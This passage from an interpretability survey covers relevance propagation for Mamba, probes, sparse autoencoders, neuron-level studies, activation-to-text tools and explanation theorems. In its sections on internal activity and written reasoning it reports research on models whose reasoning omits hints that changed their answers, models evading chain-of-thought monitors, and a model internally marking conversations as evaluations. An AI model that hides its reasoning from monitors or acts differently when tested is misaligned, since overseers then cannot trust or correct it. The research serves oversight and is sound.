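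MambaLRP corrects three problems with gradient-times-input in Mamba, the most important of which is in the recurrence. In a toy case where B equals x, the model writes Bx = x² into the state. With x = 2 it writes 4, but gradient-times-input gives 2x × x = 8. Treating B as a constant gives 4, and MambaLRP treats A, B and C this way. It applies a similar fix to the activation function, which multiplies a number by an S-shaped function of itself. The third problem is a gate that multiplies two activations. Gradient-times-input credits each factor with the whole product, which doubles the total, so MambaLRP halves it.

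Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then scored the methods by the area between deletion curves:

| Method | Mamba 1.4B, film reviews | Mamba 2.8B, film reviews | Vision Mamba, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | −0.106 | −0.043 | −0.018 |
| Mamba rewritten as a form of attention | 0.626 | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.961 | 0.820 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 1.157 | 4.715 |

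Leaving out the fix for the recurrence cut the score on photographs from 4.715 to 0.144, while leaving out either of the other fixes lowered it by less than 0.7. The score of 0.144 is also far below that of LRP without any of the Mamba rules, so a partly adapted method can do worse than an unadapted one.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps with records of where people looked. The two matched well on medical images. On natural images, they covered nearly the same area, but their intensities were almost uncorrelated. Agreement with human gaze tests only whether a map is plausible. The study also used a different explanation method for each model family, so a difference between families could come from either the model or the method.

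### Rules for operations, and what they leave open

Writing relevance propagation rules for each new model design is slow. Lee and Millan Arias avoid much of this work by writing rules for elementary operations instead. These rules covered 3,397 of the 3,421 steps in a small Mamba model. On a vision transformer, their method matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score of 1.46. They didn't report a faithfulness test for Mamba, and having a rule for every step doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

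You et al. use the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24, to show what can go wrong. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the equal-split rule gives the three inputs 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Treating the product as a single operation would give each input 8. All three versions compute the same function, and in each the inputs' shares add up to 24.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) accounts exactly for relevance in the layers it has rules for, but the relevance it assigns depends on how the network is written. For layers without a rule, the result is undefined or depends on the software's default.

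This matters in practice for linear attention, which drops the softmax. Without it, a network can multiply either the queries and keys first or the keys and values first, and programmers choose the order that saves computation. You et al. trained small linear-attention networks on handwritten digits and found that the two orders gave different LRP scores.

Newer layers require further choices about how to propagate relevance. *OSDN* (2026) lists about a dozen ways to update the state in linear-attention and state-space models. Mamba adds new information to the state, but as *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) points out, the delta-rule family also corrects what the state already holds under the current key. If a token erases an earlier memory, the propagation rule determines whether that token receives relevance for the erasure. It would receive none if the rule treated the update's parameters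 as constants, as MambaLRP does.

### Mixtures of experts and hybrid models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. AttnLRP's result on Mixtral, a model of this type, is therefore encouraging. LRP can divide relevance among the experts that ran and the weights the router gave them. Unselected experts contributed nothing to the output, so the backward pass assigns them no relevance, and it can't show how the output would have changed if the router had selected other experts.

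Other methods also have trouble with routing. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested integrated gradients, whose attributions should add up to the change in output between a baseline and the real input. On a mixture-of-experts model they didn't, and the error stayed high and unstable even with more steps along the path from baseline to input. The router can switch experts along that path, which makes the output jump, and gradients don't capture jumps. Fixing the choice of experts reduced the error, but the explanation then treats that choice as given. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a similar limit when comparing how a model processes two inputs. Each block's total contribution is still well defined, but a finer comparison inside the block is not, because the two inputs may have gone to different experts.

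Hybrid language models combine softmax attention with linear attention or state-space layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear-attention layers built the query that softmax attention used to look up information. A map of the softmax weights in such a model could show where it found a piece of information but omit the computation that determined what to look for. LRP could in principle cover both steps, but it would need suitable rules for both kinds of layer. The 15 models that Lee and Millan Arias checked for coverage included no hybrids or mixtures of experts.

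## Reading a trained language model

Relevance propagation produces one score for each input token, which suits a model that returns a single label. A language model that generates a page of advice returns hundreds of tokens, each with its own set of scores, and each token also becomes input for the tokens after it. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a complete set of attributions has 500,000 scores linking the answer to the prompt and another 124,750 linking answer tokens to earlier answer tokens.

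Adding up the heat maps for individual words doesn't help much. Suppose a model reviews a contract and ends with "so the clause is void". The word "void" depends mostly on the preceding sentence, which the model also wrote, so its heat map points back to the model's own argument. A map for the whole answer mixes what influenced the verdict with what influenced grammar and tone. Many questions about such a system also can't be settled by highlighting words in the prompt. For example, an auditor may want to know whether the model's internal activity marked the conversation as a test.

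Researchers therefore study the intermediate vectors that a network computes. In a transformer, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each attention and feed-forward layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal activity. To look for past tense, for example, one runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, saves the vector h from some layer, and fits

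$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where w and b are learned and σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression. If p is accurate on new sentences, the vector contains information about tense, in a form that a single weighted sum can extract.

A model may not use a property that a probe detects. For example, if the first entry of a two-number vector tracks tense and the final layer reads only the second, a probe could detect tense perfectly even though tense has no effect on the output. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that trained networks encoded linguistic properties that their task didn't require.

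Researchers can intervene by adding a multiple of w to h, running the rest of the model, and checking whether its verbs change. If they do, the direction affects the output. But adding a large multiple can put the network into a state it never reaches on real text, much as black squares did to image classifiers. Probes also find only properties that someone has thought to label.

Some tasks only require detecting that information is present in h. A company that wants to block requests about explosives can act on a probe's output regardless of what the model would have done with the information. The probe also adds almost no computation, because the model computes h anyway.

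### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can write labels for everything a language model might represent, so researchers looked for a way to list its concepts without labels. They started with neurons, the individual units inside the feed-forward layers. Many gave up on this approach because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in the image network Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

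The leading explanation was superposition. A network with more concepts than neurons can give each concept its own direction in the space of activity and let the directions overlap a little. No single neuron then corresponds to a concept, and someone has to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It rewrites an activity vector x as a short list of active features:

$$f=\max\bigl(0,\;W(x-b)+c\bigr)\qquad\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

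Each f_i is the strength of one feature and d_i is its direction, scaled to length 1. W, b, c and the directions are all learned, usually with many more features than x has numbers. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, the sparsity penalty, pushes most of the f_i to zero. Some newer versions drop the sparsity penalty and allow only a fixed number of active features.

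A small example shows what the penalty does. Let x = (3, 4) and b = 0, with three available directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild x with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third can rebuild it alone with strength 5, at a penalty of only 5λ, so using the third gives a lower loss. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when that strength is reduced to 4.5, because the smaller penalty outweighs the added error. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4).

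*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* lists this reconstruction error among the method's weaknesses, since the features only approximate the model's activity. The penalty in the example also favours the shortest description regardless of what the network does next, and I would be surprised if this weakness disappeared with scale.

 If later layers read the two numbers separately, the description with two features matches the mechanism better, and training rejects it anyway.

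Researchers have nonetheless used sparse autoencoders to find features that match recognizable concepts. In 2023, Anthropic used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A year later the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers forced this feature to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

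Results on practical tasks were less impressive. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests that differed from the training examples. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

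### Random baselines and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that their own field has the same problem. Attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

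A sparse autoencoder can find easily labeled features even in a random network, because the network still turns each word into a distinctive vector. It can find a feature for "Paris", for example, that anyone could label correctly. The structure comes from the text, and the network only preserves or perhaps amplifies it. A high average score for how well people or models can describe the features therefore doesn't establish that the features reflect learned computation. Some features of trained networks clearly do, especially abstract ones, but the average doesn't separate them from the rest.

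Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network in 2026, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values and trained what remained. The best results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
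| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial data from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen when a few common features account for most of the activity, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

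Defenders can fairly reply that artificial data may not resemble a language model's activity, and that an average can hide many good features. The Golden Gate result is also still evidence about that feature. But the last row of the table weakens the general argument from steering, because a dictionary with random parts supported edits just as well. Anyone relying on a particular feature needs evidence about that feature, including a comparison with a random one.

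Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would state the rival accounts of the computation, test the explanation against them and report the uncertainty. The researcher would also check whether the data could single out one explanation. In the example with x = (3, 4), a researcher can't tell from the activity alone whether there is one feature or two.

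### The return to neurons

The problems with sparse autoencoders would matter less if researchers could interpret neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. They used this finding to trace circuits, the chains of components that produce a particular behaviour, directly through the neurons.

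The boldest version of the case is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from October 2026. Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of Inception v1. After some ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same data and model size, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where larger networks had several for different kinds of car. The smaller networks didn't pack unrelated things together, although superposition predicts that they would.

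For language models, the main estimate of how many neurons can be explained comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata considers each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

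These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched the neuron develop would see one job with offshoots, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentages too precisely.

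A companion paper has firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

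- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations, based on the description alone, repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This covered only strong activations.
- The agents wrote new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

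Random text makes the prediction test fairly easy, since a vague description could pass it. The repair test is more convincing because it measures an effect on the model's output.

### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, make a different argument. Earlier work had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, and they ask what it contributes when it does. In many current models, a neuron's contribution to the residual stream h is

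$$a(h)\,d\qquad\text{with}\qquad a(h)=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

Here g, u and d are learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that is near zero when its input is strongly negative. The size and sign of a(h) change with the text, but d stays the same, so a neuron can respond to many different texts and still add a multiple of the same vector each time.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushed the output towards "John", because the software is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires didn't include the name.

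Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented related concepts.

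*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering the model with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

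### How many readable parts?

The neuron findings are the strongest evidence yet that people can understand an ordinary language model after training. But they are about the model's parts, and a large model uses very many of them at once.

The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test from Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models. For each one, the study found how many neurons had to stay on for the prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose steeply:

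| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Lipton's terms, the neuron findings make language models look more decomposable, but these counts suggest that they become less simulatable as they grow. A person who understood all 286,000 neurons still couldn't work through them to predict the next word. An explanation has to group or omit most of them, and each omission could make it wrong. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* raises the same difficulty for causal methods, whose detailed local findings are hard to combine into an account of overall behaviour.

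Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and over the past year the team shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. The update appeared less than two months after Cammarata's essay, and both can be right, because a network can have readable neurons and still be too large for anyone to explain completely.

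### Translating internal activity into text

The tools that Lindsey reports as more tractable translate a vector into words without explaining the mechanism. One simple example is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each number in a later vector responds to a small change in each number of an earlier one. The lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the result to turn an intermediate vector into a list of words.

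Some positions have very noisy derivatives, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that groups similar activity, fits a separate table to each group and learns a weight for each group. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad groups. The improved lens also uses relevance propagation on the backward pass, and it was better at recovering the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning.

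A lens returns single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system that writes whole descriptions. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer takes an activity vector h and writes a text. The reconstructor sees only that text and tries to produce h again. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original:

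$$h\;\longrightarrow\;\text{text}\;\longrightarrow\;\hat h\qquad\qquad \text{minimise }\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

It uses reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words.

According to Anthropic, the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions far off at first, but both improve with training. The descriptions aren't guaranteed to improve, because the objective doesn't reward them for being true or even readable. If the verbalizer writes "a nurse is asking about a dose, and is worried" and the reconstructor needs only "nurse" and "dose", the claim about worry could be false without affecting the score. The verbalizer and reconstructor could also drift towards a private code in which ordinary words have unusual meanings.

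The descriptions therefore need independent checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained facts that a reader could infer from the context, such as a user's occupation. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over training. They also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model's activity represented the conversation as an evaluation, although its output never mentioned this. Other methods supported these findings. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

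Even a correct description, like a probe, shows only what one vector contains, and the model may not use that information later. A translation is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with an intervention. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### What carries over to other architectures

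Probes, sparse autoencoders and translators need only vectors, which every neural language model has. They therefore transfer between architectures more easily than attention maps or relevance propagation. Architectures differ mainly in where the information is located.

A recurrent or state-space model keeps part of its information in a running state, which a vector taken from one layer's output may not show. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested several tools developed for transformers on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV, and most of them worked. Probes could recover correct answers from models that had been trained to give false ones under certain conditions, and adding vectors to the models' activations could steer their output. Using the running state improved some of the methods.

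*Towards Universality*, a 2024 comparison, found that sparse autoencoders also gave similar features in Mamba and in a transformer. The circuits were similar too, except that Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position later. A tool designed around the transformer's timing would therefore check the wrong position in Mamba.

The router complicates the evidence from mixture-of-experts models. Cammarata found dense and mixture-of-experts models about equally readable, but inneratom-ai points out that an expert's neurons fire only on tokens that the router has already sorted. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The study doesn't include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends less on which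 word the token is. That model also has an always-on shared expert, which the original removal test left intact. Including it in the count raises the share of active neurons that the model keeps under the original rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

Diffusion language models differ more. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, a common type learns to restore masked tokens in text. It can start from a fully masked answer and fill in the tokens over several steps, so the same position has a different vector at each step. A probe trained on nearly complete text may fail when most of the text is masked. *DLM-Scope*, from 2026, trained sparse autoencoders on such models and found interpretable features. Replacing a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually worsens a standard language model's predictions, but in the early layers of diffusion models it sometimes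 improved them. The results of this test can therefore mean different things in the two families.

The neuron studies all cover the feed-forward layers, which most of these architectures have in some form. They leave out how information moves between tokens, which is the main difference between the architectures. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

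### Written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This looks like the ideal explanation because it is in plain language and comes from the same model. It exists only in models that reason in text, so it can't be used to explain an image classifier or a boosted tree.

A language model's written reasoning can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

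Models trained to reason did somewhat better. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time, so a reader who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's effect on the answer.

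In these cases, the model could use the hint without writing anything down, but harder problems may require it to write out steps. In a standard transformer with 60 layers, information can pass through at most 60 layers before it has to become a written token, which the model can then read and process further. A long calculation therefore has to go through the text. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that when a harmful task was hard enough to require written steps, models had trouble hiding it from a monitor that read those steps, unless they had substantial help.

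Korbak, Balesni and colleagues based their 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* on this distinction. They called written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Reading it is an imperfect check, but it lets people catch some bad intentions before the model acts. Training could undermine this check, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks good to a reader, and a change of architecture could remove it altogether.

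Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already demonstrated one such change in 2024, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their model reads its final vector back in directly, where a language model would normally turn it into a word first, and can repeat this many times before writing anything. This removes the limit on how much the model can compute without writing. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token, raise this limit without removing it. For example, 60 layers repeated four times allow 240 steps before the next word.

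Reasoning in hidden vectors can also carry more information than reasoning in words. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for about 65,000. Hao and colleagues found that a vector could represent several possible next steps at once, which helped on problems that required search. This makes the reasoning harder to read, because a vector may not correspond to any single sentence.

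Diffusion models also produce readable reasoning, but they needn't write it in order. If a model settles the tokens of its answer before it writes the reasoning, the reasoning can't have led to the answer, even though it comes first on the page.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and to consider this when choosing training methods and architectures. Evidence since then suggests that models with standard designs are also becoming somewhat less monitorable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one of Lindsey's reasons for developing monitors that read a model's internal activity. Customers and outside researchers who see only the model's text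 can't run these monitors, because they require access to its internals.

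## What an explanation of one prediction can establish

Most people affected by a model see much less of it than a researcher does. A loan applicant gets one decision and perhaps one explanation of it, such as a list of how much income and past defaults each contributed. The applicant will probably use that explanation to guess how the model would treat other cases, such as the same application with a higher income. Several theorems now describe when an explanation supports such guesses, which depends heavily on how complicated the model could be.

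### Ruling out models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, treat an explanation as a way to rule out models. They start with the set F of all models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. The prediction for one case removes the models that would have predicted something else. The explanation then removes those that would have come with a different explanation:

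$$F\;\supseteq\;F_{\text{predict}}\;\supseteq\;F_{\text{explain}}$$

An explanation is non-trivial if this last step removes at least one model, and trivial otherwise. For example, an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but trivial.

Removing a few models is of little use if the remaining ones could still do anything. Günther and colleagues therefore add a stricter test. Draw a random sample S of other cases, and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give for them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample, it has some chance of making the list shorter:

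$$\Pr\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

The gradient of a decision tree is non-trivial but not informative. It is zero at almost every input, so a gradient of zero rules out only trees that split at exactly the applicant's income. We could move the split in any such tree very slightly without changing the output for anyone in the sample.

How much an explanation establishes also depends on what the recipient already knows. Someone who knows that the model is linear can work out the whole model from one prediction and the gradient, while someone who already knows all the weights learns nothing new from the same gradient.

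The loan tree with two independent yes-or-no inputs has an informative explanation. Suppose the applicant knows that scores lie between 0 and 1, that half of all applicants have a high income and that half have a clean record. Their own score is 0.9, with Shapley values of 0.2875 for income and 0.1875 for the record. These values sum to 0.475, so the average score must be 0.425, and the three other types of applicant must have scores that sum to 0.8. The gap of 0.1 between the two values also means that a high earner with a default scores 0.2 more than a low earner with a clean record. This leaves the following possibilities:

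| Type of applicant | Possible score before the explanation | Possible score after it | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, past default | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Low income, clean record | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Low income, past default | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.2 |

The applicant has learned a lot, but still can't tell whether a clean record helps low earners. The explanation fits a model that gives low earners 0.3 with a clean record and 0 with a default, but it also fits one that gives them 0 with a clean record and 0.6 with a default. Günther and colleagues therefore call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

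### Results for four kinds of explanation

Besides gradients and Shapley values, Günther and colleagues studied anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and no past default", along with its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same decision. A counterfactual is a different case that gets the opposite decision, such as the same application with an income of 45,000.

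| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on both slope and curvature; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| Shapley values (interventional) | Trees of unlimited depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth |
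| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Any counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the counterfactual's score is also given |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The closest counterfactual is informative because it establishes the model's decision throughout a region. If the nearest approved application is a certain distance from the rejected one, the model must reject every application closer than that. But most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so its results belong in the row above.

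The negative result holds even for additive models, whose Shapley values come directly from each input's curve. If the income curve can have unlimited detail, its height at the applicant's income gives no information about its height at a slightly higher one. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap).

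### How the proofs work

When inputs are continuous, a gradient explanation of an applicant's prediction doesn't rule out any combination of outputs on a finite random sample of other cases. A sampled case almost never matches the applicant exactly, so some small region around the applicant contains no sampled cases. Within that region, we can change any model that gives the right prediction for the applicant so that it has the reported gradient, then join the changed part smoothly to the rest. The new model fits the explanation and gives the same outputs as the original on the whole sample.

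Shapley values also depend on cases far from the applicant, so they need a different argument. If the inputs are income and age, the interventional values depend on the overall average score and on the scores of cases with exactly the same income or age as the applicant. A random sample almost never includes such a case. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny box with any score, then adjust one more box to restore the average. But a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so fitting a large enough sample can use them all, leaving none for the adjustment.

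This argument applies only to continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover the loan tree, where any other applicant has a good chance of sharing one of the two answers.

### Why a limit on slope is not enough

Suppose a model f has one input, and we know only that f(0) = 0 and that the slope there is 1. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = sin x fit these facts. They nearly agree close to zero, but at x = π the first gives about 3.14 and the second gives 0. If we don't restrict which functions f could be, f(1) could be anything.

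If we know that the slope is always between −2 and 2, the prediction alone puts f(1) between −2 and 2. Knowing that the slope at 0 is 1 doesn't narrow this range, because the slope could change immediately past 0.

A limit on curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, does narrow it. If the slope changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of x, then for positive x it lies between 1 − 0.1x and 1 + 0.1x. Adding up these slopes from zero gives

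$$x-0.05x^2\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;x+0.05x^2$$

so f(1) must be between 0.95 and 1.05. This excludes sin x, which is about 0.84 at x = 1. The guarantee weakens with distance, since f(10) can be anywhere from 5 to 15. Beyond x = 20, we no longer know whether the output is higher or lower than it was at zero.

### Credits that add up to the output

The applicant may have a simpler question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for flexible models, some popular methods can't reliably answer it. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

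- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline data.
- **Linearity:** in an additive model, each input's credit depends only on that input's own term.

Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose income is a model's only input and applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100,000. One model's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income increases, another's falls from 1 to 0, and a third always returns 0.5. For someone who earns 50,000, all three return 0.5, which is also their average score, so income gets a credit of zero. That credit therefore doesn't show whether a higher income would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

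A rising line and a falling line can give the same score and credit only at the average income, but more flexible models with opposite trends can do so at any income. For an applicant who earns 60,000, the rising line gives a score of 0.6 and a credit of 0.1. Another model could also give 0.6 at that income, but with scores that fall steadily between 55,000 and 65,000. If its average score for applicants outside that range is about 0.49, its overall average is 0.5 and the credit is again 0.1.

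Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any credit a feature receives and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both. In the worst case, a test of that behaviour based only on the credits is therefore no better than guessing. The theorem assumes that some baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood, and that the class of models can combine any behaviour inside it with piecewise linear behaviour outside. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this, and limiting the model's slope does not make the methods reliable.

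People do draw conclusions that the theorem gives reason to doubt. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained models, so the paper also reports experiments on eight datasets, with ten neural networks for each. The experiments tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The results on tables are more relevant, because the image tests were about single pixels, and people rarely use a heat map to learn about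 those.

For a specific question, running the model again can be more reliable than an attribution. For example, an auditor may want to test whether a model reacts to an input, knowing that the model's slope is at most 1. A bump of height 0.01 in the output must then be at least 0.02 wide. If the bump lies inside an interval of width 0.05, a random query in that interval hits it at least 40% of the time, and five queries find it at least 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

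In a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient provably always shows whether a model is sensitive to an input. This is consistent with the finding that gradients are uninformative, because how small the neighbourhood has to be depends on the model. An applicant who sees only the gradient can't tell whether it describes the model's response to a rise of 1,000 dollars or only to a rise of one cent.

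### No surrogate fits everywhere

Han and colleagues proved that no surrogate fits every neighbourhood unless the model is as simple as the surrogate. The theorem holds for any form of surrogate or neighbourhood, and it requires only that the measure of error be zero when the surrogate and the model match. The proof works by finding an input where the surrogate fits the model poorly and drawing a neighbourhood around it.

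The straight line with the smallest maximum error for sin x over all real numbers is y = 0, which is wrong by up to 1. The tangent at zero, y = x, is wrong by less than 0.0002 for inputs within 0.1 of zero, but by about 3.14 at x = π.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues took a neural network that predicted life expectancy and altered the inputs that each explanation method ranked least important. When they set those inputs to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark can therefore favour a method by altering inputs the same way the method does.

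This theorem allows an explanation to be accurate near the applicant and wrong only elsewhere. More troubling, Bilodeau and colleagues show that Shapley values and integrated gradients can mislead even in the neighbourhood the applicant asked about.

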